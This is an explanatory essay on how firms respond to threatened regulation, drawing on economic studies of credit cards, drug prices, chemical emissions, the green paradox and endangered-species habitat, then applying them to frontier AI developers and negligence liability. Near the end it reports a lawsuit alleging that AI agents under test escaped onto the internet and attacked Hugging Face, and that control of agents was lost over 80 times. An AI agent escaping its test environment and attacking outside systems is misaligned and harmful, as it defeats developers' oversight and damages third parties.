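In two studies, Dana and Nadler found that corporate action can increase support for legislation rather than reduce it, although the effect varied with people's political orientation. They looked at companies adopting politically contested practices, such as selling only cage-free eggs. People might conclude from such announcements that the private sector has the problem under control, or they might start to see it as something the government should regulate.

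The two sets of results may be compatible, because they concern different kinds of law. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether a modest programme reduces demand for a much stricter rule, while Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies had already started doing. When a company adopts a practice, it shows that the practice is affordable. This makes it seem reasonable to require the practice of everyone, but may also make stricter requirements seem excessive.

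If AI regulation works the same way, a developer that publishes a safety framework may increase support for a law requiring such frameworks and reduce support for one requiring government approval of new models. SB 53 fits this pattern, since many of its requirements resemble what Anthropic already did voluntarily. But one law is not enough evidence to tell whether Anthropic's example influenced the legislators.

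### Free-riding

Forestalling a law benefits every company in the industry, including those that did nothing to help. Each company would therefore like the others to do the work.

Suppose the industry in the numerical example consists of four equal firms. If the campaign would cost $60 million, each firm has to spend $4 million on its share of the 20% cut. If one firm refuses, the total cut is too small and the campaign goes ahead. Without any voluntary cuts, each firm's expected cost from the law would be $12.5 million. Suppose the other three firms' cuts lead to a milder law, with an expected cost of $10 million to the firm that refused. That firm would still have been better off spending the $4 million.

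Now suppose the campaign would cost only $32 million. To forestall it, the industry must cut pollution by 34%, at a cost of about $11.6 million per firm. All four firms would gain by acting together, because each would otherwise pay $12.5 million. But each would do better still by refusing to cut and facing the milder law, which would cost it $10 million. If one firm refuses, the campaign goes ahead, and the firms that made their cuts face a law despite having spent the money. Each firm can foresee this, so none makes the required cut.

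In Maxwell and colleagues' model, free-riding also narrows the range of cases in which firms can forestall a law, but does not eliminate it. When the necessary pollution cut is small, each firm knows that the plan depends on its contribution and would rather contribute than face a law. Maxwell and colleagues therefore favour letting companies coordinate voluntary cuts, for example through a trade association.

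Segerson and Miceli also found that free-riding can make a voluntary agreement less likely when several firms are involved. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that would face an emissions tax if it missed a collective target, and found that some firms still had a reason to take part even though others could free-ride on their efforts.

That solution suits pollution better than AI. A factory that cuts an extra ton of emissions makes up for a ton from another factory, but a developer that tests its models twice as carefully does nothing about a dangerous model that a competitor releases. The public is also unlikely to judge the industry by its average, because one serious accident at the least careful company could create demand for a law that covers all of them.

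### Applying the models to frontier developers

Frontier developers should find it easier to coordinate because there are only a few of them, and each can see that its own refusal to take part might matter. But Maxwell and colleagues warn that having fewer firms does not always lead to more self-regulation, because the number of firms also affects how hard each side lobbies and so how much restraint the firms need to show. They cite a study of an American pollution programme that found voluntary action more common in industries with many competitors.

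Competition law may also limit what developers can agree on. US antitrust law forbids companies from colluding to restrict sales or raise prices, but as far as Maxwell and colleagues knew, it did not forbid agreements to cut pollution. A shared standard for safety testing looks similar to an agreement to cut pollution, while a joint promise to delay powerful models looks more like an agreement to restrict sales.

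The firms in the basic model are identical and all want weaker rules, but AI developers differ in their safety practices, finances and political aims. Some have asked for binding rules. A developer that already takes expensive precautions might welcome a law that makes its competitors do the same. Dana and Nadler mention research suggesting that some firms go beyond legal requirements to trigger tougher regulation and raise their rivals' costs. So an AI company's voluntary restraint is weak evidence that it wants to forestall a law.

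Assuming a single government is another simplification. In the United States, campaigners can seek legislation from Congress or any of the fifty states, starting wherever a campaign is cheapest. Restraint that would satisfy legislators in one state may not be enough in another. If a large state is going to regulate regardless of what developers do, they have less to gain from forestalling laws elsewhere.

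The public also has to be able to see that firms are restraining themselves. Consumers in the pollution model cannot observe each firm's emissions, but they may be able to measure the total, for example through a city's air quality. No comparable measure exists of the danger that an AI model will escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. Outsiders can read a safety framework, but they usually cannot check how well the company tests its models. They may then disregard the developer's promises, which makes legislation harder to forestall, or take superficial measures at face value, which makes legislation too easy to forestall.

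Maxwell and colleagues assume that voluntary restraint is irreversible, and this is the assumption that fits AI worst. Their examples are a firm that builds cleaner technology into its factory, sells an environmental group the right to dictate how it operates, or permanently ties its public image to its environmental record. They state that non-binding restraint has no strategic effect. If firms could resume polluting once the threat of a campaign had passed, consumers would expect this and campaign anyway.

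A frontier developer can easily rewrite its safety framework or move its testers to other work. Some precautions are harder to reverse. If a developer removes dangerous material from its training data, for example, the finished model will not have learned from it. But the developer can choose differently for its next model, perhaps only months later. SB 53 makes published frameworks more binding. This could not help developers forestall SB 53 itself, but it might make their promises more convincing when legislators consider stricter laws.

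Reversible restraint can still forestall a law if the threat of legislation remains after the firms have acted. Campaigners who have organised once already have members, experts and a draft bill, so a second campaign would probably be easier. A developer that expects them to return has a reason to keep its promises, as a firm in Glachant's model does when it cares enough about the future. Such restraint would last only as long as the threat. An AI developer whose only reason for caution was a likely law could relax its safeguards once that law became unlikely, whereas a factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it after the campaigners lose interest.

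## Evidence from drugs, chemicals and credit cards

When a whole industry changes its behaviour under threat of a law, the threat is rarely the only possible explanation. To test for its effect, economists have mostly compared firms within the industry. If the threat is changing behaviour, the firms with the most to lose from the law, or the most influence over whether it passes, should change the most.

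### Two threats to control prices

*Strategic Responses to Regulatory Threat in the Credit Card Market* (Stango, 2002) describes how American credit card companies came under threat of an interest rate cap in November 1991. President Bush said at a dinner on November 11 that he would like to see card rates come down. One business day later the Senate voted 74 to 19 to cap them at 14%, when the largest issuers were charging 19.8%. The banks lobbied hard, the White House retracted the remark, and within about a week the House looked unlikely to agree to the cap. Some members of Congress still wanted to revisit it after 12 or 18 months, and the threat did not fade until the following April.

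The average card rate fell by more than half a percentage point within a year of the threat and by well over two points within three years. Stango compared nearly 200 issuers because he reasoned that only the largest could hope to influence Congress by cutting their rates. Around the time of the threat, the 20 largest seem to have cut their rates over one percentage point more than the others did.

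Competition could also explain this. AT&T and other large companies from outside banking had entered the card business, and they competed most directly with the biggest issuers. Better credit scoring also allowed issuers to charge different customers different rates. Stango therefore checked whether rivals' share prices rose when an issuer cut its rates. A company's rivals do not normally benefit when it cuts its prices, but they should also gain if the cut makes a cap on the whole industry less likely.

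Issuers' shares fell by over 10% in the days after Bush's remark, compared with nearly 4% for the market. When an issuer announced a rate cut during the threat, its shares rose by over 10% on average, after allowing for other influences on share prices, and its rivals' shares rose by 4% to 6%. At other times, similar announcements had no clear effect on the issuer's shares and, if anything, slightly lowered its rivals' shares.

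The published version of the study, Stango (2003), relies on this stock market evidence, which includes only three rate cuts from the threat period. The gains look smaller and less certain if that period is extended by one day to include cuts that Banc One announced. Most of the companies held only about 10% of their assets in card loans, so a 10% rise in the value of a whole company after one rate cut seems too large, which makes the size of the effect less believable than its direction.

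American drug companies faced a slower threat in 1993. Hillary Clinton took charge of a task force on health care reform in January, and leaks that spring suggested it would recommend price controls. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on Lower Prices*, studied the list prices of 106 top-selling drugs and compared 23 companies by how much they had to fear from regulation.

In March 1993 the industry's trade association asked the Justice Department for permission to enforce an agreement that members would raise prices no faster than inflation. The department refused on October 1. Yet in the six months to October, 82 of the 162 price changes in the data were increases of almost exactly 4.2%. No earlier half-year had more than one or two changes of that size.

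The figure is odd because consumer price inflation had not been above 4.0% since July 1991. But the figure matched the previous year's increase in drug manufacturers' own prices, which the head of the trade association had mentioned in a speech. The companies may therefore have kept their promise by using a fairly generous measure of inflation.

Companies that relied more on sales to the elderly were more exposed to the threat of price controls, because the government could easily impose them through Medicare, its health insurance for older people. In 1992 these companies were more likely than others to make large price increases, but in 1993 they were more likely to choose an increase of 4.2%. This supports the idea that they were responding to the threat, although the 1993 result is statistically weak.

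Ellison and Wolfram also expected more restraint from companies whose patents had longer to run, and so more future profit to protect, but they found no clear sign of it. Those companies did increase their political donations more than others, which may have been their response to the same threat.

Hospitals, pharmacies and other buyers negotiate discounts from list prices. Ellison and Wolfram had separate data on what buyers paid for antibiotics, which showed much weaker clustering. They could not tell whether the companies had tried and mostly failed to hold down the prices buyers paid, or had mainly wanted to look restrained.

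### Threat, disclosure and enforcement

Total US releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Maxwell and colleagues, whose theory of forestalling predicts voluntary cuts like these, argued that government rules were not responsible because the chemicals were unregulated. (This was not quite true of all of them, since an international treaty to protect the ozone layer covered two.)

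The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by how many people belonged to either of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. A state with many members has residents who care about pollution and organisations ready to campaign. Because pollution might affect how many people join, they used statistical estimates of membership based on other characteristics of each state, such as education and voting.

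States with more conservation group members had lower releases per dollar of industrial output. An extra member per thousand residents, compared with an average of about two, was associated with releases about 5% below the average. But releases per dollar also fell by about 9% of the average every year, regardless of membership. Conservation groups may help explain why some states were cleaner than others, but most of the 40% fall probably came from something that affected the whole country.

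A growing threat of federal regulation could explain this, but so could public disclosure. From 1987, a federal law required factories to report their releases of hundreds of chemicals, and the figures first became public in June 1989. Maxwell and colleagues cite research that found that reporting companies' share prices dropped on the day the figures came out, and that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

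Disclosure can work through the threat of regulation, by making campaigns for new laws cheaper. But executives may also have cut releases to reassure investors or neighbours, without considering new laws. Nobody collected the data before 1987, so researchers cannot check whether releases were already falling. The membership figures have a similar problem, because states with many environmentalists may enforce existing rules more strictly as well as being more likely to pass new ones.

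Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, used data on individual companies to study the 33/50 programme, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) started in 1991. The programme asked companies to help cut releases of the same 17 chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. Joining was voluntary, and companies that missed the targets faced no penalty. Innes and Sam compared 165 companies that joined with 160 that did not.

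Companies with factories in states with more Sierra Club members were more likely to join, which suggests that some wanted to forestall new laws. A recent enforcement action under existing laws also raised a company's chance of joining by about 12 percentage points, in a sample where about half the companies joined.

The EPA had said that members would get no relief from normal enforcement. But Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a company's factories by 26% to 37% and the chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Many companies may have joined because they expected regulators to treat them more gently, which is a different motive from wanting to prevent legislation.

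Reputation with customers seems to have mattered less. Companies that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join, and the EPA gave members so little publicity that researchers had trouble learning their names. Innes and Sam found some evidence that companies joined to avoid boycotts, but it was statistically significant in only one version of their analysis.

Researchers disagree about how much pollution the programme prevented, and the evidence on this is weaker than the evidence on which companies joined. Innes and Sam estimate that joining reduced releases by over 45% of members' average level in 1990, with most of the effect in the first year. They report that an earlier study put the reduction below 19%, and another argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

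### A voluntary code without penalties

The chemical industry's main trade association also created its own programme, Responsible Care, in 1989 and required all its members to adopt it. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The programme was largely an attempt to repair the industry's reputation, but the association's stated reasons also included avoiding government regulation, according to Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*.

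Responsible Care covered more than 100 management practices, such as having a programme to reduce waste, but did not specify how much waste a company had to eliminate. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for failing to meet the requirements.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members with other chemical companies, using data on about 3,600 factories from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each factory with others in the same line of business, adjusting for size. Companies were more likely to be members if they were larger, better known, or polluted more than expected for their size and type of business.

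King and Lenox found no evidence that members reduced their pollution faster than other companies, and Lenox reports weak evidence that they were slower. The comparison could miss some benefits, because the programme encouraged members to help suppliers and customers improve, which might have made companies outside it cleaner too. But the findings give little support to the idea that peer pressure and shared advice are enough to change what companies do.

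The programme does seem to have helped the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that it reduced the damage that one member's troubles did to the wider industry. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* also describes research suggesting that Responsible Care raised chemical companies' share prices by reducing public concern. If a reassured public is less interested in new laws, an industry could forestall legislation this way without its members polluting any less than they otherwise would.

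### Which firms responded, and for how long

In three of the five studies, large firms responded most. The biggest card issuers made the deepest cuts, and large companies were more likely to join Responsible Care. Companies that joined 33/50 averaged about 34,000 employees, compared with about 5,000 for those that did not. Large companies attract more attention from politicians and campaigners, and their conduct has more effect on whether a law passes. Frontier developers are few and prominent, so they probably have similar reasons to respond to the threat of regulation.

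A company can find it hard to persuade others to follow its example. In 1990, the drug company Merck promised not to raise prices faster than inflation, but no other major firm joined it then. By March 1993, when price controls had become a serious possibility, nine companies had made such promises, and twelve more did so later that year. This suggests that the threat of regulation influenced the other companies more than Merck's example did, although Merck had given them a promise to copy.

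President Clinton's September 1993 plan did not include price controls, and Congress shelved it a year later. The clustering at 4.2% then became much weaker, but Ellison and Wolfram found little evidence that the most exposed drug companies raised prices faster to make up for what they had lost.

A temporary pause can therefore have a lasting benefit. If a company raises the price of a $100 drug by 4% instead of 8%, the drug costs $104 rather than $108. Even if the company then returns to its usual increases, customers still pay less than they would have without the pause.

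Much AI safety work has no such lasting benefit, because developers have to repeat it for each new model. The drug companies' behaviour after 1993 is therefore not a good reason to expect AI safeguards to outlast the threat that produced them.

Credit card rates kept falling for years after the threat of a cap faded. Stango found only two rate increases by the largest issuers between 1986 and 1996, and neither applied to all of an issuer's customers. But Stango thought competition might better explain the later falls. The threat may have started a decline that competition kept going, or the decline might have happened anyway.

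The chemicals studies provide even less evidence about what happens when a threat ends, because the threat in them never clearly ended. The gap between 33/50 members and other companies was still there in 1995, when Innes and Sam's data end, but environmental groups were still active and the law still required factories to disclose their emissions. None of the five studies shows what companies do when a threat disappears and nothing else keeps up the pressure.

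### Conduct that outsiders cannot measure

Prices and emissions are unusually easy to measure. Drug companies' list prices were public, newspapers reported cuts in card rates, and the law required factories to report their emissions. Researchers can only study conduct that leaves records like these. Companies also have more reason to change what the public can see, so the evidence probably overstates how much the threat of regulation changes conduct in general.

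Even within an industry, companies showed more restraint on the prices that were more visible. Drug companies coordinated much more clearly on list prices than on the prices buyers paid. Ellison and Wolfram also describe a study by Erfle and McMillan of the oil price shock of the late 1970s. When television news covered the shock heavily, large American oil companies were more likely to lower the price of home heating oil relative to the price of oil for power stations. Voters were much more likely to notice what they paid to heat their homes.

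AI developers' safety work is also only partly visible. Outside researchers can test whether a released model helps with dangerous requests, but they usually cannot check how well the developer protects its model weights, how it uses unreleased models, or how it tests models internally. If developers behave like drug companies, a credible threat of regulation will change their published policies more than the work outsiders cannot see.

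Responsible Care is probably the closest of the five cases to a safety framework. Both consist largely of procedures, and both let the company make many of the decisions about what is good enough. King and Lenox warn that a shared standard can create a "smoke screen" by making companies look more alike. Without a shared standard, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn from the differences. Similar-looking safety frameworks could make it harder to tell a careful AI developer from a careless one.

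However, the law required factories to publish figures on their toxic emissions, whereas much AI safety work is hidden. King and Lenox used the emissions figures to show that Responsible Care members were not improving faster than other companies. Without such figures for AI, outsiders might not find out that a similar code had failed until a serious accident happened.

Independent checks might help. By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced Responsible Care's original codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification, according to its response in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Tuck School of Business reports later research suggesting that the changes worked, since members had become more likely to have environmental management systems that reduced toxic waste. The industry changed several things at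 once, so it is unclear how much outside verification contributed. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent would be auditors who could examine companies' security and repeat some of their safety tests.

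## When an expected rule speeds up the conduct it targets

A firm that expects a restriction may hurry to do the restricted thing first. Suppose the developer in the running example plans to release a model in March, and a bill would require the $20 million outside tests for any model released after February 1. Releasing in January instead would save the developer $20 million if the bill passes. At a 50% chance of passage, the expected saving is $10 million, so hurrying is worthwhile if the overtime, bugs and unfinished features cost less than that. The amount worth spending to hurry rises with the chance of passage, up to $20 million if the bill is certain to pass.

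### The green paradox

Economists have studied this problem most closely in fossil fuels. Sinn (2008), in *Public policies against global warming*, starts with someone who owns oil and can either extract a barrel now and invest the profit, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. The owner is indifferent between the two when

i = ΔP ÷ (P − g)

Here i is the interest rate, P is today's price, ΔP is the expected price rise over the next year, and g is the cost of extracting a barrel. Suppose extraction costs nothing, oil sells for $60 today and $63 next year, and the interest rate is 5%. The table shows what the owner has after a year under different taxes on oil sales.

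| Tax | Extract now and invest | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $63.00 | $63.00 |
| 10% in both years | $56.70 | $56.70 |
| 10% now, 20% next year | $56.70 | $50.40 |

A constant tax makes oil owners poorer but gives them no reason to change when they sell. A rising tax makes every owner want to sell now. The extra oil lowers today's price and leaves less for later, which raises future prices until waiting is again as profitable as selling now. As a result, people burn more oil today than they would with no tax, which Sinn calls the green paradox.

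Owners extract oil sooner if a tax per barrel grows faster than the rate of interest, and later if it grows more slowly. Extraction costs weaken the incentive to hurry, because owners who delay extraction also delay paying them. But producing crude oil cost only about 15% of its average price in 2006, so Sinn doubted that these costs would make much difference. Environmentalists often want a carbon tax to start low and rise so that the economy has time to adjust, but in Sinn's model such a tax can speed up extraction.

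An expected rule also discourages investment in the activity it will restrict. A coal-fired power station takes decades to pay for itself, so investors have little reason to build one shortly before a heavy carbon tax. *Coal phase-out* (2018) describes a study of both effects, which found that when investors expect substantial carbon pricing, their withdrawal from coal outweighs the rush to extract it. The rush is therefore most likely to outweigh the withdrawal when firms can speed up without building anything new.

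### A climate bill that failed

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap carbon emissions, and three senators then wrote a similar one that would have taken effect in 2013. The Senate bill needed at least one Republican vote, but Lindsey Graham, its Republican sponsor, withdrew his support on April 24, 2010, two days before the bill's public launch.

In *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2013) used the surprise to test for a green paradox. If mining companies had been selling coal early because they expected a carbon price, coal should have been unusually cheap, and its price should have risen when the bill collapsed. Lemoine looked at futures, contracts to buy coal at a set price on a later date. All of them expired before 2013, so the bill would never have taxed the coal they covered. Their price rose by $1.30 per short ton. Lemoine calculated that the expected bill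 had acted like a coal subsidy of at least 60 cents per ton of carbon dioxide.

The published version, *Green expectations* (2017), estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide to US emissions by April 2010. This is a small effect compared with the more than five billion tons the country was emitting each year. *Green expectations* also attributes the price rise to an increase in coal storage, which makes sense if coal became more valuable to keep once a tax looked unlikely.

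Lemoine's model differs from Sinn's because coal is not about to run out. Mining gets more expensive as companies use up the easy deposits, and a future tax leads them to leave more coal in the ground for good. Lemoine therefore concluded that the bill would have reduced total emissions if it had passed. Since it failed, nothing offset the extra emissions that companies produced while expecting it, and total emissions ended up higher than if no one had expected the bill.

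A single weekend is weak evidence, and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the Gulf of Mexico at the same time. To avoid relying on one event, Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, used a prediction market where people could bet on whether the United States would establish a carbon trading system by the end of 2010. The price of the bet gave a daily estimate of the chance of a law, which ranged from 0% to 57%. They compared daily changes in this estimate with changes in the price of oil for delivery up to two years later.

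Oil became cheaper when a law became more likely. Going from no chance of a law to certainty would have lowered oil futures prices by about 3.4%. Using a standard estimate of how much more oil people burn when it gets cheaper, Norman and Schlenker calculated that passing the bill would have raised current global oil consumption by 2%. They also estimated that 20 months of debate led the world to burn about one extra day's worth of oil.

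The paper also tested other explanations for the fall in oil prices. If the bill had lowered them by threatening economic growth, copper and aluminium should have become cheaper too, but their prices did not respond. Oil in storage fell along with the price, whereas weak demand would normally cause stocks to build up. The next day's change in the odds also did not predict the current day's oil price.

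The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. Nobody measured the extra oil, and the 2% depends on an assumption about how consumers respond to lower prices. The betting market was also tiny, with a median of 12 contracts traded on days with any trading. When Norman and Schlenker repeated the test for coal, which Lemoine had studied, they found a statistically insignificant fall of only about 1%. They suggest that air-quality rules were already restricting American coal so much that a climate law would have changed little.

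### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The red-cockaded woodpecker is an endangered bird that nests in old pine trees in the southern United States. Under the Endangered Species Act, a landowner could not damage its habitat once the bird had moved in. Guidelines from 1985 required landowners to protect 60 to 300 acres for each colony, and leaving 200 acres of mature pine uncut could cost an owner $30,000 to $200,000 in timber. But an owner whose trees had no woodpeckers could legally cut them all down. The National Association of Home Builders called this the "scorched earth" technique in a guide for property developers.

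Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina that surveyors had visited in 1984 and 1990. Red-cockaded woodpeckers, which the Act protects, can travel up to 15 miles to find a new home, so owners with many colonies nearby faced a greater risk of logging restrictions. After allowing for the trees' age, species and value, Lueck and Michael estimated that an owner of 50-year-old pines had a 44.1% chance of cutting them between the two visits if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171.

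Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees about three years earlier on average. Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had made large changes than that everyone had made a small one. Ben Cone, for example, began cutting his trees at 40 years old instead of 80.

They estimated that owners cut about 5,000 to 15,000 acres early to avoid the law, enough to support 25 to 76 colonies in ideal conditions. That is only 1% or 2% of the region's suitable forest, but it matters for a bird with so few colonies on private land. The effect was not statistically significant when they counted only colonies within five miles.

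*Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (List, Margolis and Osgood, 2006) estimated that the prospect of habitat protection sped up land development by about a year. The Cato Institute's *Anti-Conservation Incentives* cites four studies in which the Endangered Species Act led landowners to act in ways that harmed habitat.

How landowners respond to an expected rule depends on what the government offers as well as what it threatens. In 1995 the government introduced a "Safe Harbor" programme, under which landowners who protected a base population of woodpeckers would face no further restrictions on their land. Owners who joined no longer had a reason to cut trees to keep new birds away. *Thresholds, Perverse Incentives, and Preemptive Conservation of Endangered Species* (Langpap and Wu, 2017) models incentives that the government offers before it lists a species as endangered.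 In the model, landowners can either destroy habitat or conserve it early.

### When an AI developer would hurry

Acceleration is more likely to outweigh restraint if the firm can do something that a later rule cannot undo, such as felling trees or burning oil. Releasing a model's weights is similar, because no government can recall every copy once people have downloaded them. A developer that wants its weights to be public and expects a ban on such releases has a strong reason to release them before the ban. But if a model runs only on the company's own servers, a regulator can order the company to withdraw it.

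A large user base can make even that kind of release hard to reverse. If millions of people rely on a product at work, politicians who restrict it will annoy many voters, so a developer that grows quickly may make a strict law less likely. Forestalling has a similar effect on legislators, but there the company restrains itself rather than expanding.

Exemptions for existing products give firms another reason to hurry. Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules start. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030, and the Act's outright bans have no such exemption. In July 2026, the EU postponed the start of the high-risk rules for systems with sensitive uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, according to Forkast. Companies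 therefore got 16 more months to release exempt systems.

While that delay was still a proposal, Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quoted the MEP Lagodinsky, who warned that it would encourage companies to release the riskiest systems early, since those face the most obligations. A campaigner at Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, made the same argument. Both described an incentive, not a release that had already happened.

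The exemption most benefits a company whose product, such as software that ranks job applicants, will stay the same for years. It may discourage the company from improving the product, because a significant change would end the exemption. A frontier developer that replaces its models every year has much less to gain.

The EU AI Act gives general-purpose models a grace period instead of a permanent exemption. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, models released before August 2, 2025 had until August 2027 to comply, while later models had no grace period. But regulators could not enforce the requirements until August 2026, so an early release gained only one extra year of protection from enforcement.

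A known start date makes a rush easier to plan. In spring 1999, after North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners developed 15 to 20 times the usual annual area in a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. But a date is not essential. The landowners who feared that woodpeckers would bring restrictions on their land had no date to plan around, and oil prices responded to a bill that never passed.

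How much a rule demands also affects whether developers rush to act before it applies. After SB 53 was signed, developers had three months before it took effect, but the law mainly requires documents and reports, so they had little to gain by rushing out a model.

Finally, people must be able to move the activity forward quickly and without losing much. Southern pine grown for timber is ready to cut at 30 to 35 years, so owners who cut older trees mostly gave up scenery and hunting, not income. Oil companies can sell from storage immediately, but new wells take months. Likewise, an AI developer can release a finished model within days but cannot do much to speed up one that is half trained. Testing between training and release is the easiest stage to shorten, so a rush would probably reduce safety work.

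A rule that applies only to released models may also lead a developer to keep its best models inside the company and use them for research. If the developer expects a later rule to cover internal use, it has a reason to do that research quickly, because it would keep the results even if a regulator later stopped the experiments. Some developers may also hurry because they hope to gain a decisive advantage over their rivals.

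It would be hard to show that a particular AI release was an attempt to beat a deadline, because developers release models so often that some will come out just before any date a legislature picks. A better test, following Lueck and Michael, would compare products that a rule would burden heavily with similar ones it would barely affect. If companies shortened testing only for the heavily burdened products, expected regulation would be the most likely reason.

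### The risks of releasing early

A developer that rushes a release also takes on risks that the landowners did not face. A company exempt from a new statute can normally still be sued under general law for negligence or defective products. Suppose that releasing in January instead of March adds a 5% chance of a $300 million court award. The expected cost is $15 million, more than the $10 million the developer expected to save by avoiding the tests. A court could also treat internal messages about beating the deadline as evidence that the company had been careless.

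A rushed release also attracts attention. If the model causes a serious accident, legislators may pass a stricter law than the one the company was trying to avoid and may refuse to exempt existing products. A company that expects to release many more models has a lot to lose from such a law.

These risks should deter a well-funded company from rushing out a public product that could cause obvious harm. They deter less when the harm would be hard to trace to one developer, as it might be if a criminal used a modified copy of openly released weights. They deter research inside the company even less, because outsiders may never learn about it and nobody has grounds to sue until it causes harm.

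## Future liability for decisions made today

Courts can hold a developer liable for conduct that predates any specific rule against it, whereas most new statutes apply only to later conduct. Time limits on suing usually run from the injury or its discovery, so if a frontier developer skips a safety test in 2027 and someone is injured years later, a judge could examine that choice in the 2030s. The prospect of a lawsuit therefore gives a developer a reason to take care with its current model, not just to prepare for later ones.

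In the expected-sanction formula, p (the chance that a legislature enacts the rule) is effectively 100% for lawsuits, because the law already exists. The uncertainty is in q, because a developer has to guess what a court will consider reasonable, with few precedents to go on.

### The four parts of a negligence claim

Suppose the developer in the running example declines to spend $20 million on outside testers, and a criminal then uses its model to shut down a hospital group's computers. To win a negligence suit, the hospitals must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

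A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions to protect someone else. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as professionals, owe this duty to their customers. But the hospitals may never have been customers. A researcher quoted in Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) considers it unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm.

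Breach means failing to take reasonable care. One test, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, is whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it would have reduced the chance of harm, and L is the size of the harm. If $20 million of outside testing would have cut the chance of an attack causing $1.5 billion in harm by two percentage points, it would have prevented $30 million of expected harm, so skipping it was a breach. If it would have cut the chance by only half a point, it would have prevented $7.5 million, and skipping it was reasonable. Not everyone accepts this definition of negligence, and few juries do the arithmetic.

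Courts also look at what other companies do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), risk analysis and third-party audits as an emerging baseline. If most frontier developers hire outside testers, a developer that doesn't will look careless, so one company's voluntary practice can eventually raise the legal standard for its rivals. But a company cannot defend itself just by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In a 1932 case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

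Causation is probably the hardest part to prove. The hospitals would have to show that testing would have led the developer to fix the weakness, and the developer could reply that the criminal would have used another company's model. The harm must also have been foreseeable. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that this requirement is hard to apply to language models, because a developer cannot predict what a model will produce in response to a new input. But courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and developers' own safety frameworks list cyberattacks among the dangers.

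The developer might also argue that the criminal broke the chain of causation by jailbreaking the model (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). *The AI Criminal Mastermind* would allow this defence only for sophisticated jailbreaks, since otherwise a developer with weak safeguards could rely on it too.

Finally, the hospitals must have suffered a kind of damage that the law compensates. Many US courts refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, so injured patients would have a stronger claim than a hospital that only lost revenue. If a dangerous model hurts nobody, there is no ordinary negligence claim, although some scholars want courts to award damages for near misses.

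### Safety records as evidence

A developer's own documents can help prove breach and foreseeability. Internal test results may show that the developer knew about a danger. A published safety framework may show that it knew of a suitable precaution, and breaking its own policy is evidence of carelessness, though usually not conclusive.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used such material in a suit against OpenAI in November 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, and cites the company's admission that it had lost control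 of agents over 80 times during testing. He is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance, but the same facts would be useful in a negligence case.

Warnings to investors can serve the same purpose. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it disclosed that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), a suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, four nonprofits quoted another warning from Anthropic's filings. They want a court to restrain the companies before a catastrophe instead of awarding damages after one.

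The prospect of such suits gives a developer a reason to fix the problems it finds, but also a reason not to look for them or write them down. *Operational Agency* (2026) uses the tugboat case to argue that a developer with safety logs and risk assessments has a duty to act on them. If courts accepted that but did not penalise companies for failing to test, developers could reduce their liability by not testing. This problem is smaller where testing is customary, because a developer without test results looks careless. SB 53 also helps by requiring large developers to publish a framework, even if it could later be used against them.

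### Liability compared with regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better:

- **Knowledge.** Liability works well when companies understand the risks of their activities better than the government does, because it leaves the choice of precautions to them.
- **Ability to pay.** Liability deters less when a company could not pay for all the harm it might cause.
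- **Escaping suit.** Liability also deters less when victims might not sue, for example because they cannot tell who harmed them.
- **Administrative cost.** Lawsuits cost money only after someone is harmed, while a regulator has to inspect companies that never cause an accident.

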